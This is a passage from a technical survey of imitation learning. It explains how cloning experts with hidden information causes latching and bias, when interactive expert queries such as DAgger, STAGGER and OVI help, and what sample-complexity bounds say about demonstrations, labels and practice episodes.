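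To see why this works, consider all the training episodes that reach the same history $h_t$. If $o_i$ is the response to action $a_i$, the hidden fact has the following distribution across these episodes:

$$P(\theta \mid h_t) = \frac{P(\theta)\prod_{i<t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(o_i \mid \theta, h_i, a_i)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(\theta')\prod_{i<t} \pi(a_i \mid h_i)\,P(o_i \mid \theta', h_i, a_i)}.$$

The learner chose its actions without knowing $\theta$, so the factors $\pi(a_i \mid h_i)$ are the same for every $\theta$ and cancel. This leaves the posterior that treats past actions as interventions. The loss is lowest when the learner's prediction after history $h_t$ equals the average of the expert's answers over this posterior. In recordings of the expert, the corresponding factors are $\pi^*(a_i \mid \theta, h_i)$, which depend on $\theta$ and don't cancel.

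DAgger also collects the expert's answers in situations the learner reached, so it provides the same correction if the policy receives the history. In early rounds, the expert may choose some of the actions, and those actions carry information about $\theta$. The resulting bias fades as the learner's own episodes come to make up most of the data.

Ortega and colleagues stress that the two methods have different motivations. DAgger addresses covariate shift, and its advantage over cloning shrinks as the learner predicts the expert more accurately. When the expert uses a fact hidden from the learner, cloning has a bias that neither more data nor a larger network will remove.

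Stored recordings generally can't replace the expert here. Once the learner's action differs from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to another recording that begins with the learner's action doesn't help, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. The exception described earlier, in which Vuorio and colleagues recover the right policy from demonstrations alone, requires each demonstration to include every state-action pair infinitely often.

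### The causal bandit

Ortega and colleagues also simulated the five-armed slot machine described earlier, in which an expert favours the one special arm. They ran each imitator three times, for 20 pulls each time. The imitator that treated its past actions as evidence settled on the special arm in one run and on an ordinary arm in the other two. The imitator that treated them as interventions pulled the special arm at least eight times in the last ten pulls of every run.

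Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) turn this into a test with adjustable noise in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, a separate paper from their work on persistent wind. A context $c$, drawn at random at the start of each episode, determines which of $K$ arms is correct. The learner never sees a reward, but after every pull it sees positive or negative feedback, which is wrong with probability $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. The expert pulls the correct arm with probability $1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$ and otherwise pulls one of the others at random.

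An off-policy learner, such as a behavioural clone, computes the first of the following posteriors, and an on-policy learner computes the second:

$$p_{\text{off}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}\pi^*(a_i \mid c)\,P(o_i \mid a_i, c), \qquad p_{\text{on}}(c \mid h_t) \propto p(c)\prod_{i<t}P(o_i \mid a_i, c).$$

Each then acts as the expert would, averaged over its posterior.

In an example with $K = 5$, $\epsilon_{\text{exp}} = 0.1$ and $\epsilon_{\text{obs}} = 0.2$, the learner's first pull is wrong and the feedback is negative. An expert pulls an arm with probability 0.9 if it is correct and 0.025 if another arm is, a ratio of 36. Negative feedback has probability 0.2 if the pulled arm is correct and 0.8 if it isn't, a ratio of 0.25.

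| After one wrong pull with negative feedback | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Factor on the odds of the pulled arm against one other arm | 36 × 0.25 = 9 | 0.25 |
| Probability that the pulled arm is correct | 69% | 6% |
| Probability of pulling it again | 63% | 8% |

In this clear example of latching, the off-policy learner becomes more confident in the arm after evidence against it. If it repeats the pull and again gets negative feedback, the probability rises to 95%.

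### When latching sets in

The two posteriors also determine how much noise latching requires. We assume that the feedback is right more often than not and that the expert favours the correct arm. The factor from one action is $L = (K-1)(1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}})/\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$, which is 36 in the example, and the strength of one piece of feedback is $R = (1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}})/\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$, which is 4.

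Suppose the off-policy learner is already nearly certain of a wrong arm. It then behaves like an expert for whom that arm is correct. It pulls the wrong arm with probability $p = 1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$ and the correct arm with probability $q = \epsilon_{\text{exp}}/(K-1)$. Pulls of the remaining arms don't affect the odds between these two. On average, each step changes the log-odds of the wrong arm against the correct one by

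$$(p-q)\ln L \;-\; (p+q)(1-2\epsilon_{\text{obs}})\ln R.$$

The first term is the supposed evidence from the learner's own actions, and the second is the real evidence from the feedback. Since $L = p/q$, dividing by $p+q$ shows that the change is positive exactly when

$$\frac{L-1}{L+1}\ln L \;>\; \frac{R-1}{R+1}\ln R.$$

Both sides apply the same increasing function, to $L$ on the left and to $R$ on the right, so the condition is $L > R$. A wrong belief can therefore sustain itself indefinitely if and only if a single wrong pull with negative feedback raises the odds of the pulled arm.

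In the example, $L$ is 36, far greater than 4, and the odds of the wrong arm typically grow by a factor of about 11 per step. With this expert, latching is possible once more than 1 in 37 pieces of feedback (about 2.7%) are wrong. If the expert made a mistake half the time, $L$ would be 4 and the threshold would be 20%. A more reliable expert is therefore more dangerous to clone in this task. The learner doesn't latch onto a wrong arm in every episode, since it may start with the correct arm or find it before becoming confident in a wrong one.

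For the on-policy learner, the first term is missing. The change is then negative for any wrong arm, provided the feedback carries some information.

Simulations by Swamy and colleagues fit this analysis. They ran the on-policy and off-policy learners with five arms for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials for each combination of noise levels. The on-policy learner matched the expert except when feedback was wrong exactly half the time. The off-policy learner had a sharp boundary between success and failure, and it tolerated more feedback noise when the expert made more mistakes. In one setting where it failed, it kept repeating its first arm and was right only a fifth of the time. Vuorio and colleagues similarly found that a policy that treats its own actions as evidence matches the expert only if the expert is noisier than the environment.

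These learners were calculated from the true probabilities, so neither limited data nor a weak network can explain the failure. Vuorio and colleagues also cloned the expert with a recurrent network, which can remember earlier steps, and generated fresh demonstrations for every update. The network closely matched the off-policy calculation and latched in the same way.

Swamy and colleagues go further and claim that preventing latching requires interaction with the environment. Their own bandit problem is a counterexample under idealised conditions. An expert who sometimes errs will eventually pull every arm many times, so infinitely long demonstrations would meet Vuorio and colleagues' condition.

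### Why early errors matter less on-policy

In the bandit, no learner can match the expert on the first pull, but an on-policy learner can match it later. Swamy and colleagues call such a task asymptotically realizable, meaning that some policy in the learner's class comes to match the expert as the history grows. They ask whether the learner's average performance per step approaches the expert's.

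Let $\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t)$ measure the mismatch between the learner's and the expert's actions at step $t$ after histories that the learner produced, and let $\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t)$ measure it after histories that the expert produced. Their main theorem gives one bound for each, up to constant factors:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)}{T} \le u\,\limsup_{t\to\infty}\epsilon_{\text{on}}(t), \qquad \lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi^*)}{T} \le \sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\epsilon_{\text{off}}(t).$$

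Here $u$ is the recoverability bound, the most that one wrong action can reduce performance if the expert acts from then on. The second sum also includes an error for whatever the learner can't yet infer from the history. A similar on-policy bound covers methods like GAIL.

Suppose a learner makes a mistake in each of the first 20 steps and never again. If it makes these mistakes on its own histories, they add at most $20u$ to the total cost, an amount that becomes negligible when divided by $T$ as $T$ grows. If the learner only has a guarantee on the expert's histories, each mistake could add as much as $T$, as in the quadratic bound for cloning, and dividing by $T$ still leaves as much as 1.

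The theorem yields a useful guarantee under two conditions:

- *Identifiability.* As the episode continues, the history must reveal whatever about the context affects the cost of an action. The formal version requires this under every policy in the learner's class. In the bandit it fails if the feedback is wrong half the time. It could also fail if the learner stopped trying some of the arms, so the proof for the bandit assumes that the learner occasionally pulls an arm it didn't intend to.
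- *Recoverability.* The bound $u$ must stay finite as episodes get longer. In the bandit a wrong pull costs one reward and has no later consequences, so $u = 1$.

Under these conditions, an on-policy learner whose long-run error falls to zero matches the expert's average cost. Its total cost may still be higher, because the total includes the extra cost it incurred while finding out the context.

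### Running at an unknown speed

Swamy and colleagues tested the prediction about history in two simulated running tasks. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run at a target speed that changes from episode to episode. The expert knows the target, while the learner sees only whether it is running too fast or too slowly. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to do the same, but the learner gets no information about the target until the environment reveals it at step 200.

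Each learner received either the current state alone or the current state plus the previous four states and actions. Adding this history lowered the average return of behavioural cloning in both tasks, as one would expect if the policy relied too much on its own earlier actions, but caused no sharp decline for DAgger. In HalfCheetah, DAgger with history eventually predicted the expert's actions better than DAgger without it. In Ant, every method's error fell when the target appeared, and DAgger's fell by a particularly large amount.

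DAgger had more labels than cloning in these tests, so its advantage doesn't come only from where they were collected. Both methods began with 25 demonstrations and had the same training budget, but DAgger then added labels from 180 episodes in HalfCheetah and 225 in Ant. Comparing each method with and without history is more informative, though that comparison rests on four runs. Because the history window was five steps, the tests also give little evidence about whether a learner can work out a context over a long episode.

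Vuorio and colleagues provide stronger evidence that expert queries solve the problem, because they gave cloning unlimited demonstrations. They used two similar running tasks and a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped. Only the expert knew which version was in use. In all three tasks, cloning with a memory did much worse than an imitator that could see the hidden variable, while DAgger quickly came close to that imitator. In their version of Ant, the robot had to run to a hidden goal. The robot couldn't tell the goal's direction from a single noisy observation, so it could set off the wrong way, and the expert's labels also taught it how to recover.

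The experiments supported the theorem less well for methods like GAIL. In the lunar lander, GAIL did better than cloning but worse than Vuorio and colleagues' method, and in both running tasks it did worse than cloning. It also failed in the bandit. They explain that a deterministic policy can always maximise GAIL's learned reward, even when the expert acts randomly. They also found GAIL difficult to train.

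### Answers that the learner cannot use

Expert queries correct what the learner infers from its own actions, but they can't supply a fact that never becomes visible to it. If the bandit's feedback is wrong half the time, the learner will do no better than chance when it acts alone, even if the expert named the correct arm throughout training. The same is true of the tail light in the motorway example.

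Training on the expert's labels can make a learner do worse than guessing. Suppose fog hides a barrier with an opening on the left or the right, and only the expert knows which. Half the labels are "steer left" and half are "steer right". A learner trained with squared loss will predict their average and drive straight into the barrier.

A hidden fact that becomes visible too late causes a related problem. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty* (Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau, 2026) studies a simulated clinic with four doctors. About 100 patients call one after another, and the receptionist must immediately assign each to a doctor or turn them away. About a quarter are urgent, and they tend to call late. The penalty for turning away a patient is 200 if they are urgent and 50 if they are routine. Assigning a patient to a doctor they didn't prefer carries a tenth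 of that penalty.

The researchers trained the same small network on three expert programs. All three re-solve the scheduling problem at every call but make different assumptions about later calls. The table gives the average cost of each resulting policy on 1,000 test cases. Each method used 4,000 training episodes.

| Expert | Assumption about later calls | Cost after cloning | Cost after DAgger | Urgent patients turned away after DAgger |
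|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-information | Knows the actual calls | 2,137.4 | 1,957.0 | 11.5% |
| Deterministic | Uses a single estimate | 1,961.9 | 1,943.3 | 11.5% |
| Two-stage stochastic | Weighs 30 possible futures | 1,678.5 | 1,674.2 | 6.0% |

The full-information expert has by far the lowest cost when it runs the clinic itself, at 1,299.2 compared with 1,647.2 for the two-stage expert, but its students do worst. DAgger reduces their cost by 8.5% because it collects answers for schedules that an expert with foresight would rarely have reached. They still do far worse than the two-stage expert's students, for whom DAgger makes almost no difference.

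An invented case shows why more answers from the full-information expert don't close this gap. One appointment is left, a routine patient is on the phone, and there is a 40% chance that an urgent patient will call later. Refusing the routine patient costs 50, and accepting costs 200 if an urgent patient then calls and nothing otherwise. The full-information expert knows whether an urgent call is coming, so it accepts in the 60% of cases where none is, and its average cost is $0.4 \times 50 = 20$. A student that copies its most common answer always accepts, at an average cost of $0.4 \times 200 = 80$, though always refusing would cost 50. The two-stage expert doesn't know who will call, so it chooses the lower average cost and refuses every time, which a student can imitate.

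The averaged advice of experts who each know the future is not the best advice for someone who doesn't. Gawas and colleagues argue that this difference in information causes a shortfall however well the student learns. Their evidence comes from one synthetic scheduling problem, but the argument doesn't depend on its details. Cloning a two-stage expert that considered only five futures gave a cost of 1,758.3 after 3.8 hours of training, while DAgger with the full-information expert took 13.5 hours to reach 1,957.0.

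### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Even if the hidden fact becomes visible, the learner may already have made a mistake it can't undo. In the game with the boxes, opening one reveals where the prize is, but if the game ends there, the learner can't use that information. It wins half the time, no matter how many answers the expert gave in training.

Swamy and colleagues use a cliff to show how badly an off-policy learner can do although its error goes to zero. At step $t$, a driver who is still on the road goes over the edge with probability $1/(t+1)$. The probability of surviving $T$ steps is

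$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdots \frac{T}{T+1} = \frac{1}{T+1}.$$

After 100 steps, the driver is still on the road in about 1% of episodes. As $T$ grows, the driver spends nearly the whole of an average episode at the bottom of the cliff. (The published proof adds the probabilities of falling at each step as if the driver could fall more than once, which gives an impossibly large cost. The corrected calculation supports the same qualitative conclusion.)

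This example doesn't show an advantage for expert queries, though, because $u$ grows with $T$, so the on-policy bound gives no useful guarantee either. An interactive expert can still supply more labels near the edge, if the learner gets there without falling.

### Looking before acting

Now suppose the player can listen to one of the boxes before opening it. Listening costs a tenth of the prize's value and reveals whether the frog is inside. A sensible player who doesn't know where the prize is would listen first, always find it, and end up with 0.9 of its value, compared with an average of 0.5 from opening a box at random.

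The expert already knows where the prize is and never listens. The policy that counterfactual teaching produces is an average of the expert's actions, so the probability that it listens is

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,\pi^*(\text{listen} \mid \theta) = 0.$$

Asking the expert more questions won't change this, because its answer is to open a box whatever state the learner reaches. Imitating a privileged expert, meaning one with information the learner won't have when it acts, cannot encourage actions whose only purpose is to gather information. *To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) lists this as a well-documented failure of imitating such experts.

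The problem doesn't arise in the bandit because every pull both follows the expert's example and produces feedback. Even there, Vuorio and colleagues note that the policy that treats past actions as interventions may not identify the hidden variable as quickly as possible. An expert that experiments before performing the task, like the one Lampinen and colleagues used, would supply the missing examples, but an expert who already knows the hidden variable has no reason to experiment.

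### Changing the expert, or using its knowledge differently

If the expert is a program, an engineer can change it to suit the student, as Warrington and colleagues (2021) do in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs*. A POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) is a task in which the agent doesn't see the full state. According to *Informed POMDP* (2023), their method constrains the expert so that imitating it produces an optimal policy for a student with partial observations. In the game with the boxes, such an expert would have to listen first, even though it already knows the answer.

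This requires considerable control over the expert. *Leveraging Fully Observable Policies for Learning under Partial Observability* (2022) points out that the expert must be differentiable and modifiable, and is trained from scratch together with the student. That rules out human experts and any existing program that the engineer can't retrain.

Song and colleagues study a milder change, for cases where the student's observations reveal most of the state but not all of it. Let $b_t(s)$ be the probability of hidden state $s$ given the history. They define the decodability error at step $t$ as

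$$\epsilon^{\text{decode}}_t = \mathbb{E}\big[1 - \max_s b_t(s)\big],$$

which is the probability that the best guess about the state is wrong. One possible student draws a state from $b_t$ and does what the expert would do there. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1, this student loses at most $2\sum_t \epsilon^{\text{decode}}_t$ compared with the expert. In the original game with the boxes, the error is one half and the bound is 1, while the actual loss is one half.

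The size of this error depends on how predictable the environment is. If the state changes deterministically, a student that has identified it once can track it from its own actions, even when some later observations are unclear, but random changes keep creating new uncertainty. Song and colleagues show theoretically that imitating a privileged expert can compete with ordinary reinforcement learning when the dynamics are deterministic. When the dynamics are random, imitation may leave an error that no amount of training removes. In simulated walking tasks with camera images, they also found that imitation became less competitive as they added noise to the motors.

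Their experiments also showed that the best expert for the original task isn't always the best one to imitate. Students sometimes performed better, and predicted the expert's actions more accurately, when the expert had trained with extra motor noise. An expert trained this way has to choose movements that still work when it is slightly out of position, and these also suit a student that is slightly wrong about where it is. Like the two-stage expert in the clinic, this expert gives up some of its own performance to behave in a way that a less informed student can use.

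Another approach uses the hidden information only to judge the student's actions, instead of training the student to imitate a privileged expert. *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) trained an expert on the full state, then used DAgger to teach its behaviour to a policy that saw only images. The student learned quickly at first but levelled off below the best performance, possibly because the expert relied on information that the images didn't contain. The paper's alternative was reinforcement learning with two networks. The critic, which estimates how good each action is, received the full state during training. The policy received only images, and the robot needs no other network after training.

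*Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) uses the same division of labour for tasks where a robot has to look for information. The critic receives the hidden state or readings from extra sensors, and uses them to estimate how much better or worse an action was than the policy's usual behaviour. The policy then learns to repeat the better actions. An action such as listening at the box can receive credit for the success that follows, even though no privileged expert would have suggested it. However, the learner needs a reward signal, and someone must provide the hidden information during training.

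## How many queries, episodes and demonstrations are needed

The resources used in imitation learning include recorded trajectories, expert labels, environment episodes and computation. A recorded trajectory takes one run by the expert and yields $T$ state-action pairs. An expert label is the expert's answer about a single state. An environment episode takes one run by the learner, with or without labels. Most theorems count only one of these resources, so two results can seem to conflict over whether interaction helps when they are only counting different resources.

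Below, $N$ is the number of queries, episodes or demonstrations, depending on the theorem. The shortfall $\Delta = J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi^*)$ is the extra cost of the learner's policy $\hat\pi$ over a whole episode compared with $\pi^*$, and $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor".

### When the policy is a table

In the simplest problems, the number of states $S$ is small enough for a policy to be a table with one entry for each state at each step. The entries are separate, so knowing the right action in a state at step 3 doesn't help in the same state at step 4. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) studied these "tabular" problems, with step costs between 0 and 1, in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*.

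If the expert follows a fixed rule, cloning copies it correctly wherever the recordings show that state at that step, and guesses elsewhere. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at a certain step with probability $p$. All $N$ recordings miss that state with probability $(1-p)^N$. The average probability of meeting an unseen state at that step is therefore

$$\sum_{\text{states}} p(1-p)^N \le \frac{S}{eN}.$$

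Substituting this error rate into the quadratic bound for cloning gives $\Delta \le ST^2/(eN)$. With 100 states and 100 steps, it takes about 370,000 recordings to bring the bound down to 1.

Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor, even if it queries the expert during $N$ episodes of its own. A route with $T$ junctions illustrates why. Each junction is drawn at random from many types, most of them rare, and one wrong turn puts the car in a ditch for the rest of the trip. The learner's driving doesn't affect which junction comes next, so it meets the rare types no more often than the expert did, and the expert's answers are useless once the car is in the ditch.

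Queries are more valuable when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes, because a learner that makes one can ask how to recover. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) adds this assumption to the tabular problem as a recoverability bound $u$ on the reward lost through one wrong action. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) summarises the result as a number of trajectories that scales with $uT$ for interactive learners and $T^2$ for offline ones, where $T$ is the episode length. With $T = 100$ and $u = 5$, interaction reduces the number of trajectories by a factor of about 20.

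The advantage disappears if $u$ is close to $T$. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows that in such problems an error rate of $\kappa$ in a single state can lead to a loss on the order of $\kappa T^2$, even when the learner trains on states it visits itself. To keep the loss proportional to $T$, the learner would need an error rate that shrinks as episodes get longer.

### Paying with practice instead of demonstrations

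A learner that knows exactly how the environment responds to each action can learn from fewer demonstrations and without queries. The algorithm MIMIC-MD, from the 2020 paper, copies the expert in every state that the recordings contain. In other states, it chooses actions that bring its distribution of states close to the expert's. Its shortfall is at most of order $ST^{3/2}/N$, so at $T = 100$ it needs roughly a tenth as many demonstrations as cloning. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) shows that MIMIC-MD can be run efficiently and that the factor $T^{3/2}$ is unavoidable when there are three or more states.

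If the learner doesn't know how the environment responds, it has to find out by practising. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, list separately how many demonstrations and how many practice episodes many algorithms need, with rewards scaled so that an episode's total is at most 1. Tabular cloning needs on the order of $TS/\Delta$ demonstrations. An algorithm by Xu and colleagues needs $\sqrt{T}S/\Delta$ demonstrations and $TS^2A/\Delta^2$ practice episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions.

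For 100 steps, 100 states, five actions and a shortfall of 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 demonstrations for cloning, and 10,000 demonstrations plus 500 million episodes for the other algorithm. The figures ignore constants and logarithms and describe worst cases, but they suggest that replacing demonstrations with episodes makes sense only if episodes take almost no time or money to run, as in a fast simulator.

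Li and colleagues also analyse their own algorithm, which chooses from given classes of reward functions and environment models. The number of demonstrations it needs depends on the size of the reward class, and the number of episodes depends on the complexity of the model class. Both numbers fall as the variance of the returns falls. Their lower bound on the number of episodes shrinks exponentially as the number of demonstrations grows, so it is weak for a learner that already has many.

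### When one policy serves every step

Practical policies usually choose actions with the same network weights at every step, which makes recordings more informative than if each step had its own parameters. Foster and colleagues show that cloning then does much better than the quadratic bound suggests.

They assume the problem is realizable, meaning the learner's class of $B$ policies contains the expert's policy. Let $R$ be the largest possible total cost of an episode, which is $T$ if each step costs at most 1. When all the policies follow fixed rules, a simplified version of their argument has three steps.

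1. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner disagrees with the expert at least once in an episode. The two pass through the same states until they first disagree, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is acting.
2. If they never disagree, the learner's episode costs the same as the expert's. Otherwise it costs at most $R$ more, so $\Delta \le R\rho$.
3. A policy with a given $\rho$ fits all $N$ recordings with probability $(1-\rho)^N \le e^{-\rho N}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in the class that fits all the recordings therefore has $\rho \le \ln(B/\delta)/N$.

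Together these give

$$\Delta \le \frac{R\ln(B/\delta)}{N}.$$

The published theorem also covers learners that choose their actions at random. It has a somewhat larger constant and applies to cloning with the log loss $-\ln\pi(a \mid s)$.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings of 100 steps and $\delta = 0.05$, the simplified bound on $\rho$ is 1.7%, so the shortfall is at most 1.7. Using 1.7% as the error per step in the quadratic bound gives 168, which is more than the largest possible shortfall in an episode. This older calculation combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. The error per step reaches 1.7% only if the errors are concentrated in a few episodes, but the quadratic bound is tight only if they are spread out, with about one in each bad episode.

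In the example of 100 driving steps with one hazard, the rule "brake if the light is on" disagrees with the driver in only 2% of the steps, but it does so at least once in every episode, so $\rho = 1$. A single recording is therefore enough to eliminate it, provided that the learner can represent the driver's rule and training finds it.

DAgger's corresponding bound is $uT\ln B/N$ if each of its $N$ episodes is fully labeled. This is no better than the bound for cloning when $R = T$ and $u$ is at least 1. Foster and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $T/N$ that applies to interactive learners, even with two states, two policies and $u = 1$.

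In an invented example that makes the lower bound plausible, one trip in $N$ is foggy from start to finish, and the learner doesn't know whether the expert uses the headlights in fog. There is about a 37% chance that $N$ trips include no fog, whether the expert or the learner is driving. If the learner has seen no fog and guesses wrong, it incurs a loss of 1 at every step of a foggy trip, even though the expert could correct the mistake at any moment.

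These results are consistent with the tabular ones. If each step has its own independent rule, $\ln B$ grows in proportion to $T$, so cloning's bound becomes quadratic again and interaction can reduce it to $uT$. Foster and colleagues consider shared weights the more relevant case, since virtually all empirical work uses them.

An expert who acts at random is harder to copy. The shortfall is then at most of order

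$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2\ln B}{N}} + \frac{R\ln B}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome. When the first term dominates, halving the shortfall takes four times as many recordings. In the worst case $\sigma = R = T$, and the number of recordings needed grows as $T^2$. Here too, no interactive algorithm does better for every class of policies.

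Experiments with a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider support the main prediction. With rewards scaled so that longer episodes were not worth more, the clone's shortfall did not grow significantly with the horizon. The shortfall did grow with length in a third task, where a network had to close nested brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute this growth to longer sequences needing a more complex expert, which makes $\ln B$ larger.

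The learners in these experiments had the same network architecture as the experts, so they could represent the expert's policy exactly. *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) calls problems "agnostic" when the learner can't assume this. If the best policy the learner can represent still makes errors at a rate $\epsilon_0$ per step, Foster and colleagues' bound for the simplest form of cloning includes a term of order $RT\epsilon_0$, which more data does not reduce. The network that is too weak to recognise pedestrians reliably has this limitation.

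### Counting labels one at a time

Both bounds for shared policies count whole trajectories, so a learner that asks one question per episode gets the same count as one that asks 100. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. On a 100-step foggy trip, the driver's answer at one step shows whether to use the headlights, and the other 99 answers add nothing.

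Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger with one label per round. The learner runs its current policy, picks one of the visited states at random, asks for the expert's action there, and updates the policy immediately. For a deterministic expert within the learner's class, the shortfall after $N$ labels is

$$\Delta \le \frac{uT\,[\ln B + 2\ln(1/\delta)]}{N}.$$

$N$ recorded pairs make up only $N/T$ trajectories, so the bound for cloning is of order $RT\ln B/N$. Suppose an answer to a query costs $C$ times as much as a recorded pair, for example because the expert has to judge an unfamiliar situation. For the same money, STAGGER then has the better guarantee if $C$ is well below $R/u$. With $R = 100$ and $u = 5$, the two guarantees break even when an answer costs about 20 times as much as a recorded pair.

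If we ignore constants and $\delta$, cloning would need about 1,400 recordings, containing 140,000 labels, to reach a shortfall of 1 with a million candidate policies. STAGGER would need about 7,000 labels, a twentieth as many, but also 7,000 episodes, five times as many as cloning. Li and Zhang do not count the effort of practice, which suits a simulator better than a real robot.

In four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps, STAGGER often needed far fewer labels than behavior cloning, and on several tasks it did at least as well with half as many. The advantage was smaller on the easier tasks.

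The experiments go beyond the theory, which covers discrete actions, because the robots' actions were continuous. Counting disagreements is not useful for continuous actions, since two steering angles are practically never identical. What matters is whether small differences stay small. In an invented balancing task, a robot's distance from the balance point doubles at every step unless it corrects its position:

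$$s_{t+1} = 2s_t + a_t, \qquad \pi^*(s) = -2s.$$

If the expert always starts at the balance point, every recorded state-action pair is $(0, 0)$. A clone that outputs 0.001 in every state has a squared error of $10^{-6}$ on the recordings, but after ten steps the robot is more than 1 unit from the balance point. If queried at $s = 0.5$, the expert answers $-1$, which shows that the robot has to correct its position. Recordings in which someone disturbed the expert would also show this.

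### Combining recordings with queries

A learner usually has some recordings before it asks its first question. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the recordings and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is not much worse than that of cloning or STAGGER alone. In some problems it does far better than either, as they show with a task that has four kinds of state:

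- On the edge of a cliff, where the expert spends most of its time, any wrong action is fatal.
- On a safe slope, where the expert occasionally ends up, the right action leads back to the edge and a wrong one leads to a rest area.
- In the rest area, which the expert never visits, a learner that doesn't know the way out stays until the episode ends.
- At the bottom of the cliff, no action helps.

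Cloning learns the edge but not how to leave the rest area, so it is safe only once its recordings cover almost the whole slope. STAGGER could learn how to leave the rest area from one query, but its early policies keep falling off the cliff. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings and how to leave the rest area from a query. It matches the expert with on the order of $S/T$ recordings, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of queries. Cloning can still fail badly with on the order of $S$ recordings, as can STAGGER with on the order of $ST$ labels.

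For a method that combines recorded demonstrations with expert queries to work well, the recordings have to cover the dangerous states adequately. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, the combined method did much better than the others when it started with 800 recorded pairs. With only 200, it still had to explore the edge first. The combined method also worked well on the four control tasks, where each expert answer counted as two recorded pairs, if the share of recordings was suitable.

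### When the learner can represent only the values

An expert's policy may be hard to represent for reasons unrelated to performance. Suppose two roads to a town are equally good and a driver chooses between them by some complicated personal habit. A learner that clones the driver has to learn the habit, but one that knows how good each road is can take either.

In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) study learners that can represent the expert's value function but not necessarily its policy. The value function is $Q^*$ from the analysis of DAgger, with rewards in place of costs. The learner never observes rewards or values. It has a list of $V$ candidate value functions, one of which is correct, and can query the expert for actions.

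Their algorithm, OVI, learns the policy one step of the episode at a time. For each step, it does the following.

1. It runs the policy learned so far to reach that step in many episodes, and asks for the expert's action in each state it reaches.
2. It finds the candidate value function under which the expert's answers beat the learner's current actions by the most.
3. It makes actions with a high value under that candidate more likely, and returns to the second stage with the same labels.
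4. After enough repetitions, it keeps the average of the resulting policies for that step.

The procedure works because the true value function is one of the candidates. If no candidate shows much advantage for the expert over the final policy, the true one doesn't either. The number of queries needed for a shortfall of $\Delta$ is of order

$$\frac{T^5R^4\ln A\,\ln(V/\delta)}{\Delta^4},$$

up to further logarithmic factors, where $R$ is now the largest total reward. The size of the policy class doesn't appear in the formula. The guarantee is too weak to plan an experiment with, however. For $T = 10$, $R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.1$, it gives a billion queries before the logarithms.

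Two variants need fewer queries. OVI+ reuses expert labels and collects fresh unlabelled episodes, which reduces the number of queries to order $T^3R^2\ln(V/\delta)/\Delta^2$, or 100,000 in the same example, but it needs as many episodes as before. Q-OVI reduces both queries and episodes to a rate of $1/\Delta^2$, but it has to work through an explicit list of value functions, which is impractical for neural networks.

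### Why recordings are not enough for value-based learners

Viano and colleagues also prove that a learner with the same candidate value functions can't achieve a comparable guarantee from recordings alone. For example, suppose two roads at a junction are equally good for a driver who knows the area, and the driver always takes the left one and reaches the destination. The right one leads to a second junction, where one turning is correct and the other is a dead end, but no recording shows which is correct.

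The two candidate value functions agree at the first junction and disagree at the second. A learner that chooses only by value goes right half the time and then guesses wrong half the time, so it misses the town on a quarter of its trips. More recordings of the driver going left would not help. This matches the paper's result that algorithms that derive their policies from the candidate values can fall short by at least 1/4 with any amount of offline data.

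A clone would avoid the second junction by always going left. The more general lower bound applies to every offline algorithm, including clones. In the paper's construction, the trip has many possible starting points, and the side that leads to the unfamiliar junction varies from one to the next. An offline learner therefore has to see how the driver leaves nearly every starting point. It needs at least on the order of $S/\Delta$ recordings, even though episodes last only two steps and there are only two candidate value functions. OVI solves the same problems with a single query in a state the expert never visits.

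Knowing the reward function is not enough either, even when the learner can query the expert, because the learner may still not know which actions lead to high reward. Viano and colleagues construct problems with two-step episodes in which any interactive learner that knows the reward function, but has no information about the values, needs on the order of $S/\Delta$ rounds.

OVI was tested in four simulated control tasks. The experts were networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the learners also had two hidden layers, with 2 to 64 neurons in each. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of labels on their own trajectories. Cloning and DAgger did well with 64 neurons per layer, but their returns fell as the networks shrank. OVI did better than both across the range and still performed well with two neurons per layer. SPOIL,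 an earlier value-based method without queries, generally got worse faster than OVI as the networks shrank.

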